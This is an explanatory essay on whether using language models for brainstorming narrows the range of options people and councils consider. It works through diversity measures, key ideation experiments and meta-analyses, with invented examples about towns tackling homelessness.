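# Does AI-assisted ideation narrow the range of options in value-laden decisions?

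## What does it mean for a range of options to narrow?

AI-assisted ideation is the use of a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to suggest ideas before a person or an organisation decides what to do. It is now common in offices, including in government. In the *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), run by the state's association of counties (NYSAC), 63% of 299 county employees used at least one generative AI tool, and idea generation and policy development were among the common uses. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in small Pennsylvania municipalities. Two-thirds used such tools at least monthly, though mostly for writing, summarising and meeting notes. Neither survey shows how often a model's suggestion becomes a decision.

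Experiments on ideation have repeatedly found that a model's help often improves each person's ideas but makes different people's ideas more alike. The usual example is an experiment with short stories. Whether this should concern a town council depends first on what "more alike" means, because several different things can narrow and researchers measure them in different ways.

### What a language model does when someone asks it for ideas

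A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities come from training on a large amount of human writing and then from post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, largely by rewarding preferred answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents the possible answers as a tree. Each node is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token, and each full path is one answer the model could give, with its own probability; the user sees one of these paths.

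When someone asks a language model for ten ideas in one chat, the seventh depends on the first six, because they are now part of the text the model is continuing. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes a list of fitness products that opens with a smart device for tracking progress and then keeps combining sensors with feedback. People similarly tend to stay close to the first examples they have seen, which psychologists call fixation.

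Options can also narrow across users. A birdwatcher and a software engineer thinking about fitness products start from different memories, and in Deng and colleagues' illustration, the birdwatcher might come up with a hiking app that follows the migration seasons. But if they type the same question into two fresh chats, both answers come from the same probability distribution, a point Lennart Meincke, who has measured the variety of ChatGPT's ideas, makes in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* Users can shift the probabilities by changing the question, for instance by telling the model to answer as a described person (persona prompting), but most presumably don't.

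### Option sets and value-laden decisions

An option is a course of action that a decision-maker could choose. An option set is all the options that a person, or a group taken together, actually considers. A town could do hundreds of things about homelessness but consider only a handful, and that handful is its option set. Deng and colleagues point out that later screening and refinement can improve the options without adding variety that was missing at the start.

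A value-laden decision is one on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently. Homelessness policy is an example. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) evaluates such policy by what people are actually able to do and be, while other frameworks use utility or the resources people receive. Two councillors may accept the same figures and still rank a shelter and a flat in opposite order, because one counts beds per dollar and the other asks whether residents can lock their own front doors.

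US federal rulemaking is a much larger example. Agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments from anyone. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from companies, advocacy groups, law firms, labour unions and private individuals. Around 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Even so, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Some of that disagreement must be about facts, but it is hard to believe that all of it is. Where it is about values, there is no established right answer, so nobody can check a list of options by whether it contains one.

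### One list, the pool and the choice

Suppose ten towns each want to reduce homelessness. The towns and all numbers about them are invented. In one scenario, each council works alone; in the other, all ten ask the same language model. The second scenario is a small monoculture, a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. In both scenarios, each town then adopts one measure.

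| Invented example | Alone | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Options on each town's list | 3 | 8 |
| Distinct options in the ten lists together | 20 | 12 |
| Towns behind each adopted measure | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 1, 1 |
| Effective number of adopted measures | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Each council in the right-hand column weighed eight options instead of three. But the 80 entries on the ten lists cover only 12 different options, eight fewer than when the towns worked alone. Any two towns now share at least four options, whereas two towns working alone could share none. Collective diversity, which is how much the ideas of different people or organisations differ from one another, has therefore fallen. Such a fall is called homogenisation, whether the individual ideas get better or worse.

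Deng and colleagues found in real data that a pool of lists can be narrower even when the individual lists are just as varied. They compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each producing ten fitness products, and sorted the ideas into 28 categories. Within a list, new categories appeared at almost the same rate, 1.020 per idea for people and 1.023 for sessions. The difference was visible only across lists. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while the first ideas of ten sessions covered 8.7. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 4.2.

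Adopted measures can become more alike while the pool of options stays as wide as before, if every town finds the same option at the top of its list. They can also become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a state grant that pays only for shelters. So we can conclude little from six towns adopting the same measure without a baseline, meaning the similarity we would expect without the effect being tested. In the invented example, the left-hand column is the baseline, but real studies have to construct one.

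### Counting options

The number of different measures that the towns adopt falls from eight to four. This plain count treats a measure with six towns behind it like a measure with one. The effective number of options takes the shares into account: it is the number of equally common options that would give the same variety. If $p_i$ is the share of towns that adopt measure $i$, the Shannon entropy is $H = -\sum p_i \ln p_i$, and the effective number is $e^H$. For the towns that worked alone, one measure has a share of 0.3 and seven have 0.1 each:

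$$H = -(0.3\ln 0.3 + 7 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.361 + 1.612 = 1.973, \qquad e^{1.973} \approx 7.2$$

For the towns that used the model:

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.461 = 1.089, \qquad e^{1.089} \approx 3.0$$

Taking the exponential of entropy gives the effective number, a measure from ecology that doubles when diversity doubles. Lou Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006) explains it with two communities, one of eight equally common species and one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse. Its entropy is 4 bits, against 3 for the first, while the effective numbers are 16 and 8. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose the effective number for the same reason when they compared the variety of factual claims in the output of 27 models.

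Jost also shows that, for effective numbers of this kind, the diversity within an average list multiplied by the diversity between lists equals the diversity of the pool. Each list made with the model holds eight options, and the pool's effective number cannot exceed 12, so the diversity between lists is at most 12/8, or 1.5. The ten councils have therefore produced the equivalent of at most one and a half wholly different lists. When the towns worked without the model, each list held three options. If ten of the 20 options in that pool turned up once and ten turned up twice, the pool's effective number is 18.9 and the diversity between lists is 6.3.

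The effective number alone can hide how dominant one option is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sorted 617 metaphors about time from 15 models by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 85% of the answers and the rest were scattered, yet the effective number was 1.86, close to what two equally common images would give. So it makes sense to read the effective number alongside the share of the most common option (30% and 60% for the two sets of towns).

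A range of options can also narrow because the options become more alike. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) divides diversity into three components: how many types there are, how evenly they occur and how different they are from each other. The effective number leaves out the third, so three designs of night shelter count for as much as a shelter, a rent subsidy and a law against evictions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) criticizes the whole family of ecological measures for this omission and proposes related measures that take similarity into account. The effective number also depends on what the analyst counts as one option. Splitting every option evenly into a version for families and a version for single adults doubles the effective number, even though the towns' plans are unchanged.

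The share of unique ideas is easier to understand but also easier to get wrong. One version divides the number of distinct ideas by the number of entries. In the invented pools, that gives 20/30, or 67%, for the towns alone and 12/80, or 15%, for the towns with the model. Part of this fall is an artefact, because longer lists contain proportionally more repeats. If the towns with the model had kept all 20 options, the share would still have dropped to 25%. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) avoids pooled ratios for this reason, because it compares 50 model answers to each question with about three human ones. Deng and colleagues' data show how large the artefact can be. Among 990 ideas from GPT-4o, 48% were unique concepts, compared with 99% of the human ideas. In pools of 100 ideas drawn from the same material, the figures were 86% and 99%.

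Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compare human and model essays at equal sample size. They call an argument unique if nothing else in the sample substantially overlaps with it. For a group $G$ in which argument $i$ has $d_i$ overlapping partners, the expected unique share in a random sample of $m$ is

$$U_m(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{|G|-1}{m-1}.$$

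Each fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument $i$ contains none of its partners. For the measures that the ten towns adopt, the formula gives a unique share of 70% without the model and 20% with it across all ten towns, but 78% and 32% for random samples of five. Because the unique share changes with sample size, it means little when reported without one.

A unique idea is not necessarily a good one. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, an analysis of large collections of product and business ideas, found that the ideas least similar to the others were not generally the most valuable.

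### Comparing texts

To count options, someone must first sort them, which is slow work for thousands of ideas. Most studies let software compare the texts. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. For $N$ ideas with vectors $z_i$ of length one, the average pairwise cosine similarity is

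$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} z_i \cdot z_j .$$

Ten ideas make 45 pairs. Some papers, including *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), subtract the average similarity across pairs from one and call the result diversity.

Similarity scores can reflect wording rather than ideas. Deng and colleagues found that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, phrased differently, scored only 0.37 for similarity, while a model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both described in terms of sensors and a companion app, scored 0.71. Because people vary their phrasing more than a model does, this error tends to make people's ideas look more varied than they are and a model's ideas look less varied. The error could be worse for policy options. "Pay landlords who accept tenants without references" and "Fine landlords who refuse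 tenants without references" share most of their words, but a council could be evenly divided over which to choose.

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts judge whether two ideas are similar, using proposals for washing clothes with less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water are described in different terms, but both rely on a pressurised fluid, and people judge them to be similar. Two proposals that both mention microbubbles can work quite differently, since the bubbles might float the dirt away in one and scrub it off when shaken by ultrasound in the other. Yang and colleagues had a language model break each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, and gave the most weight to mechanism. The resulting similarity scores agreed with the judgments of 12 experts 31% better than embeddings did. This weighting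 suits engineering, but for proposals about homelessness one might care more about who pays and who can refuse. Rios-Sialer argues more generally that diversity is meaningful only once the people concerned have said which differences matter to them.

One partial check is to have a model rephrase all the ideas, because a gap that comes only from human phrasing should shrink when the same model has reworded everything. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) did this with all 400 of its product ideas and compared the similarities before and after. Another partial check is to apply several measures to the same ideas. Deng and colleagues expressed the gap between people and GPT-4o in units of the spread between repeated samples. Sorting by category gave gaps between 5.0 and 6.8, the share of unique concepts gave 4.6, and an embedding score that compares each idea with the average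 of all the others gave 16.4. People came out ahead on every measure, but the size of their lead depended heavily on which measure was used, and Deng and colleagues warn that the comparison does not establish one true gap.

Suppose the proposals of the ten towns have an average similarity of 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues give two baselines for judging whether that is high, both from model answers. A similarity of 0.7 is typical of pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same question. Their median is 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Answers to unrelated questions have a much lower median, about 0.11. Researchers still dispute what level of similarity is too high, and the most useful baseline, answers to the same question from people who had no AI, is often missing.

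### Coverage

Unlike these measures, coverage shows which options have gone. It is the share of one group's options that another group also finds. (In ecology, the word means how completely a sample represents the population it came from.) Suppose the towns working alone found 20 options and the towns with the model found 12, nine of which were among the 20. The model-assisted pool then covers 9/20, or 45%, of the unaided pool and adds three options that no unaided town thought of. In the other direction, the unaided pool covers 9/12, or 75%, of the model-assisted one. Reports do not always make the direction obvious. Spangher and colleagues find that 18–30% of model feedback on proposed federal rules matches real comments. This is the share of the model's points that people also raised, so it does not show how many of the people's points the model missed.

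A varied set of options can still have low coverage. Kim and colleagues asked Google's Gemini for deliberately diverse essays on public debates, and 82% of its main arguments were unique, compared with 65% among human writers. Yet those essays covered only 55% of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made. Much of the extra variety came from arguments that none of these writers had raised. That need not be a fault, since a small group of invited writers will also miss some arguments. Coverage also gives every missed option the same weight, so omitting the only measure a minority of residents could accept lowers the score no more than omitting a fourth kind of shelter.

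## What did the main experiments find for individuals and for groups?

The best-known experiments on AI-assisted ideation appeared in 2024 and 2025 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Their exact numbers are therefore out of date, but their designs and measures are still relevant because later studies keep using them.

### The short-story experiment

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. They randomly assigned each writer a topic (an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet) and a level of AI help. A group of 95 wrote alone, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers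 could read it but not copy and paste it. Requesting ideas was optional, but 88% of writers with access did so at least once. The comparison includes those who never did, so it estimates the effect of having access to AI ideas and is not biased by which writers chose to use them.

Another 600 people, ordinary readers rather than editors, then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without yet knowing that some writers had had access to AI. Doshi and Hauser averaged the ratings into two indices. Novelty combines how novel, original and rare a story seemed. Usefulness combines how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. Access to one AI idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%, or 0.31 and 0.45 points. The gains are statistically solid but fairly small.

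The gains were also uneven. Before writing, everyone took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible and were scored on how far apart the words were in meaning. Among writers with low scores, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers judged their stories up to 26.6% better written. Writers with high scores gained almost nothing, so the two groups' stories were rated about the same. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas made the best stories better than what creative people wrote alone.

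The writers seem not to have noticed any of this. Writers with AI access rated their own stories no higher than writers without it did, and those who thought poorly of their own stories were no more likely to have asked the AI for an idea.

### What the similarity percentages are percentages of

The stories from the two groups with AI access were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser computed an embedding of each story and took the cosine between it and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The paper expresses these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, which is easy to misread as "the stories became about a tenth more similar". They didn't. Among the stories written without AI, the scores span 8.10 points from the lowest to the highest, and the percentages are shares of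 that span:

$$\frac{0.87}{8.10} \approx 10.7\%, \qquad \frac{0.72}{8.10} \approx 8.9\%.$$

Wan and Kalman (2025), who extended the experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, mistakenly describe the similarity scores themselves as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%.

The span is an unreliable measure of spread because it depends only on the two most extreme stories and tends to grow with the sample. The standard deviation would be better. In a bell-shaped sample of 95, the span is about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation would be roughly 1.6 points, and the effect of one AI idea would be about half of that. This is only an estimate, but it is consistent with the p-values that Doshi and Hauser report. If it is right, a random story from the one-idea group would be more typical of its group than a random unaided story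 is of its own about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI idea had no effect. So the pool did become narrower, but a reader comparing a few stories from each group would probably not have noticed.

A second comparison helps to explain the first. Writers with access to one AI idea produced stories 4.29 points closer to that idea than unaided stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser report this as 5.2% of the unaided stories' average score of 82.85. The 10.7% was calculated on a different base, so the 5.2% represents a change about five times as large. The stories showed fixation on the AI ideas, and because GPT-4's ideas resembled one another, the stories did too.

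### Does every writer gain while the pool loses?

Doshi and Hauser compare this pattern to a social dilemma, such as overfishing, in which each person benefits from doing something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. A writer who learns that readers prefer AI-inspired stories has a reason to use more AI, and as more writers do the same, stories become more alike. They offer this as an analogy and a caution, but many people have since repeated it as a finding.

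Suppose that using AI gains a writer $g$. Suppose it also costs each of the $n$ people who share the pool of stories, including that writer, an amount $c$ in lost variety. There is a dilemma when

$$c < g < nc.$$

The writer benefits from using AI if $g$ is larger than $c$. If $g$ is smaller than $nc$, the total loss is larger than the writer's gain. If $g$ is larger than $nc$, the pool loses variety but people are still better off overall. The experiment provides some evidence about $g$ but almost none about $c$, because readers rated the stories one at a time and nobody asked them what they would give up for a more varied collection.

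Even $g$ is less clear than it seems, because Doshi and Hauser did not pay writers for good ratings, the writers could not tell that their stories had improved, and the most creative writers hardly improved at all. Writers might still want the help because it saves work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines the effect of how many people in a pool use AI, which the story experiment held fixed. When all adopters work with the same AI agent, each person's work improves and takes less effort, but collective diversity declines as adoption grows. This makes the dilemma more plausible, but it does not measure how much the lost variety matters.

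The gain could also shrink as more writers use AI, since a story is novel only in comparison with other stories. In the word game *Scattergories*, players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who copies an AI tool's most likely answer therefore risks scoring nothing. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses the game to test a mathematical model of people who compete with the help of the same AI tool. The paper proves that, in this model, stronger competition makes their answers more diverse, though still less diverse than would be best for the group. Competition for novelty therefore weakens the dilemma without removing it, but such competition is probably missing in much of public policy. Towns aren't rewarded for having a homelessness measure that no other town has, and a council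 may well find a measure easier to defend if its neighbours have already adopted it.

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every click on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt, which writers could neither change nor follow up. They list this among the limits of their design. Wan and Kalman sent GPT-4 the prompt for an adventure on a different planet 30 times, and the resulting plots had an average similarity of 90.99 on the 100-point scale. They then had GPT-4o write plots in the style of ten invented personas. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.93, though the change of model may account for part of the gap. New writers who were given these more varied plots produced stories as diverse as those of people who had no AI.

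Doshi and Hauser showed that giving many writers nearly identical ideas makes their stories somewhat more alike. This is a narrower claim than "AI help makes stories alike", and how much the difference matters depends on whether people writing their own prompts would ask for different things.

### When people write their own prompts

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) let people use ChatGPT however they liked. Of the 36 participants, 31 started by pasting in the task word for word, and most went on to add context, ask narrower questions or request more answers. Using a fixed prompt in an experiment is therefore less artificial than it seems, though giving people a single fixed answer doesn't reflect how they use a chatbot.

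Anderson and colleagues analysed ideas from 33 students, creative professionals and people in other jobs such as nursing. Each person did four eight-minute tasks during a video call. In two, they suggested ways to make a toy (a stuffed animal or a jigsaw puzzle) more fun, and in the others they suggested what would happen if, for instance, gravity suddenly became so weak that objects could float away. They used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for two of the four tasks. For the other two they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

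Here each person produced a list of ideas, so Anderson and colleagues could measure narrowing within lists and between people separately. They found some narrowing between people. The average distance between an idea and the average of everyone's ideas for that task was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They found no narrowing within lists, where a separate score for how far each idea lay from the same person's other ideas was 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards. People also came up with more ideas per task with ChatGPT (8.4 against 7.3), and their ideas fell into 27% more categories, so participants looking only at their own lists had good reason to be pleased with them.

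Anderson and colleagues conclude that the homogenisation came from ChatGPT offering similar ideas to different people, and that it did not make individuals more fixated. They suggest that people can see their own lists and keep going until the ideas are varied enough, but cannot see anyone else's. One participant said of ChatGPT's repetitions, "When I want more, I want different more." Their explanation fits Deng and colleagues' comparison of people with GPT-4o. However, Anderson and colleagues' evidence against fixation is thin, because with 33 people, their data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.04 in the within-list score.

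The evidence for homogenisation between people also has weaknesses. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 0.74 ideas that no other participant had when using ChatGPT and 0.97 when using the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other ways of scoring uncommon ideas also showed no reliable difference. The homogenisation result depends on embeddings, which partly reflect wording, and 29 of 36 participants had pasted at least some of ChatGPT's text into their lists. Some of the similarity may therefore come from ChatGPT's phrasing.

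Nobody in this experiment worked without a tool, so the gap could come from the cards adding variety as well as from ChatGPT reducing it. Eno and Schmidt designed the cards to steer people away from obvious ideas. Anderson and colleagues had expected that the cards might instead reduce variety, since the deck is small and everyone draws from it. They think this didn't happen because a card, unlike ChatGPT's finished-looking suggestions, is so far from an answer that each person has to interpret it, and people interpret it differently.

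### A brick and a fan

Lee and Chung (2024) found larger effects in a set of brainstorming experiments that did include people without any tool. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, they asked participants to solve everyday problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenager, making a toy or designing a dining table. Some participants used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, some searched with Google, and others had no technology. Raters found ChatGPT users' ideas the most creative, although the tool helped more with incremental ideas than with radical ones.

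In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recomputed this part of the result from the raw data and got the same numbers, with gains between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations. In the experiment they examined, they found no detectable relationship between ratings and the time people spent on their answers. People who spent longer presumably edited ChatGPT's text more, though time is a crude proxy for effort. If editing doesn't improve ratings, people who want a good rating have little reason to change what ChatGPT gave them, and their edits are one of the few ways their answers could come to differ from each other.

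In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) used the same data to measure how similar the ideas in the whole pool were to one another. Each participant had submitted only one idea, so any similarity was between different people's ideas. They measured it mainly with an embedding model from Google. According to Knowledge at Wharton, ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse than those from the other groups in 37 of 45 comparisons. The result is consistent, but the comparisons draw on only five experiments, so they are not all independent.

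The widely quoted 6% figure comes from a task in which participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, meaning that they didn't overlap with anyone else's. Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, an announcement from the researchers' own institute, adds that nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while every human-generated idea was unique. The 6% depends on the size of the group, but the nine identical names are harder to explain by group size.

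Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own thinking with web searches produced the most unique concepts, even though Google, like an AI chatbot, is a single tool that millions of people share. This may be because a search in 2023 returned pages about bricks and fans, and the person still had to invent the toy.

One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. Meincke and his co-authors suggest that its task may have been so constrained that it left little variety to lose. That is possible, but *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies and found a small overall effect that was stronger in constrained ideation tasks, which is evidence against that explanation.

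Many participants typed similar prompts, as in the study by Anderson and colleagues, so the convergence partly reflects how people used ChatGPT. Lee and Chung also designed their tasks to measure individual creativity, not to compare pools of ideas. Meincke, Nave, Terwiesch and three colleagues raise this caveat themselves in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*.

It also shows that the diversity of ideas depends heavily on the model. On a scale where business students' ideas scored 0.773, those from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.585 and those from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756. But o3-mini, a later model from the same company, scored 0.495 and often suggested desk organisers.

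### From toys and stories to policy and ethics

Finding ways to reduce homelessness is like inventing a toy from a brick and a fan in that both are open questions with many acceptable answers. In both cases, people can ask a model for ideas, use some of them and add their own. The task about weak gravity also resembles part of policy analysis, since an impact assessment lists the consequences of a change. If people who ask a model similar questions about toys get similar answers, there is no obvious reason why the same wouldn't happen with questions about housing.

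One difference from real value-laden decisions is that very little depended on the ideas in these experiments. Doshi and Hauser offered no bonus for a good story, and Anderson and colleagues gave participants a $17.50 gift card for an hour's session. Higher stakes could work in either direction. An official who has to defend a decision in public might search for longer, or might settle for the model's most conventional suggestion because it is the easiest to defend. The only hint in these studies is slightly worrying, though harmless when the task involves a jigsaw puzzle. Participants credited themselves with 48% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used ChatGPT and 64% when they used the card deck, and one said ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off".

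No one had to live with the results, either. The nearest thing to an affected party is the teenager in Lee and Chung's gift task. Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT raised creativity whether or not people saw a problem as calling for empathy. But a gift has one recipient, whom the giver wants to please, whereas a night shelter affects the people who sleep there, the neighbours and the taxpayers, and some of them will object to any version of it.

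These experiments differ most from value-laden decisions in what counts as good. All of them average their raters' scores. Between 9 and 14 people rated each of Doshi and Hauser's stories, and a story that everyone gives a 5 gets the same score as one that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 9. That hardly matters for a story about pirates, but if the proposal is a shelter next to a school, the split is the main thing a councillor would want to know. Other experiments use essays on public questions, which are closer to this kind of decision.

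High-quality ideas can make up for a narrower range in product development, but not in value-laden decisions where people disagree about which ideas are best. As *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* explains, a company can discard its bad ideas, so it needs only its best ones to be good. In that study, college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each of 400 products, half invented by students and half by GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, yet they took 35 of the top 40 places. A company could reasonably accept the narrower range and sell the winners, because purchase intent gives it a single ranking. A divided council has no such ranking, so eight excellent plans for shelters would still leave the councillor who wants flats without an acceptable option.

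## How large is the loss of variety, and when does it not appear?

The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task, prompt or model. Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have estimated how much AI help reduces collective diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a large loss of 0.86. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of De Rooij and Biskjaer's work, reports a small loss of 0.334.

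### What the two numbers mean

Both numbers are standardised effect sizes. They take the difference between the average scores of two groups and divide it by the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average similarity or diversity score in a group, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. A loss of variety is negative for Holzner and colleagues because they score diversity, and positive for De Rooij and Biskjaer because they score similarity. Holzner and colleagues also apply a small correction for small samples.

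Suppose we pick one AI-assisted idea and one unaided idea at random. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the probability that the AI-assisted idea is more typical of its group than the unaided idea is of its own is $\Phi(|d|/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 73% for the large estimate and 59% for the small one, compared with about 64% for the short stories that Doshi and Hauser collected.

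The spread in the denominator depends on what a study compares. Averages of whole pools vary much less than single ideas, so the same raw difference gives a far larger figure when divided by the spread of pool averages. Deng and colleagues' gaps of 5 to 16 between people and GPT-4o were calculated with the spread between repeated samples, so they can't be compared with 0.334.

An effect size also does not show how many options have been lost, because a small average effect can accompany a noticeable loss. Suppose 100 people each propose a different measure against homelessness, and the average similarity between any two proposals is 0.40. If ten of these people instead propose the same measure, fewer than 1% of the pairs become identical and the average similarity rises only to about 0.405, but the effective number of options falls from 100 to 79.

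### Why the estimates differ

Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants, and most of the data concern how creative the ideas are. People with AI help did slightly better than people without it (an effect size of 0.27). Only four of the studies, with 1,017 participants and six effect sizes, measure diversity. They cover research proposals, business ideas and two sets of short stories, one of them from Doshi and Hauser's study. The other short-story study had 59 human participants and 60 language models, so it seems to compare people with models rather than with people who had a model's help.

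One of the six effects is much larger than the rest, and without it the average loss falls to 0.66. Holzner and colleagues identify it only by a number, but their subgroup averages suggest that it comes from one of the two academic samples, either the research proposals or the comparison of people with models. Doshi and Hauser's experiment supplies two of the six effects, presumably one for each group with AI access. If so, the two are not independent, because both are measured against the same 95 unaided writers.

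The six effects also disagree with one another far more than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −1.33 to −0.40, but that describes the average and not what the next study will find. A rough range for the true effect in a new study of the same kind adds the variance between studies (0.310) to the squared standard error of the average (0.237²):

$$-0.863 \pm 2.776\sqrt{0.310 + 0.237^2} \approx -2.5 \text{ to } 0.8$$

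The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t-distribution and is large because there are only six effects. So even the meta-analysis with the large estimate does not rule out that AI help could make ideas more varied in some settings.

De Rooij and Biskjaer had more to work with: 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they searched for work published between 2022 and early 2026, and every study had to compare people using AI with people working alone. Some studies measured similarity with embeddings and others asked experts to judge how varied the meanings were. Because one study often contributes several effects, they used a three-level model:

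$$d_{ij} = \mu + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Effect $i$ in study $j$ is the sum of the overall average $\mu$, the study's departure from that average ($u_j$), the effect's departure from its study's average ($v_{ij}$), and sampling error ($e_{ij}$). Modeling the effects this way prevents a study that scores the same stories in five ways from counting as five studies.

The smaller estimate is probably the better average, since it draws on about five times as many studies and excludes comparisons with models alone. It may somewhat understate the effect of AI help on people who use it, because some of the 19 studies compared published essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and many of the later writers and artists presumably used no AI. Both averages come largely from studies of models that people no longer use. Newer models have not necessarily reduced the problem. Deng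 and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas varied less across sessions than GPT-4o's.

### Defined problems and open-ended ones

For policy, the variation between tasks matters more than the average loss of variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. In Dolan's examples, listing creative uses for a paperclip is divergent thinking, and suggesting ways to improve public transport is idea generation. Homogenisation was strongest in idea generation, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

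Reducing homelessness is clearly the same kind of task as public transport. Both are defined problems whose answers have to fit what a city can do. Dolan suggests that users rely more on the model's predictable suggestions when a task demands specific solutions. This is plausible, since almost anyone can think of an unusual use for a paperclip, but few people have ready ideas about bus timetables.

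There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The 19 studies were not randomly assigned to types of task, so the idea-generation studies may also have used different models, prompts or measures. The formula for $d$ could also produce part of the pattern. If ideas about a defined problem differ less in how typical they are, the standard deviation is smaller, and the same raw increase in similarity gives a larger effect size. For example, an increase of 2 points gives a $d$ of 0.25 when the standard deviation is 8 and 0.5 when it is 4.

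In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the same 61 students listed unusual uses for everyday objects and proposed new features for products such as virtual-reality glasses. On the five days when half of them worked with ChatGPT, the average similarity between ideas was higher in the ChatGPT group, by 0.13 for the uses and 0.11 for the product features. In raw terms, the product task, which was more constrained, showed no extra homogenisation.

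*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) points the other way from the meta-analysis. People wrote down their own ideas and then refined them with a model, which in one version of the experiment made suggestions. These suggestions narrowed the range of unusual uses for objects but left product ideas as diverse as before. The paper's explanation is that a product has to meet a real need, which each person must first identify, so that a suggestion serves as inspiration and not as an answer. (A version in which the model only asked questions made the ideas more diverse.)

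This explanation could also apply to councils. A council that starts from its own residents' complaints will bring different needs to the model than its neighbour does, while one that just pastes in "How can a town reduce homelessness?" brings none. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect a larger loss of variety in policy than in open-ended tasks, but how a council defines its problem may matter as much as the type of problem. The scores also measure only how alike the ideas were, not whether the missing ideas would have suited bus passengers, drivers or the people who pay for the buses.

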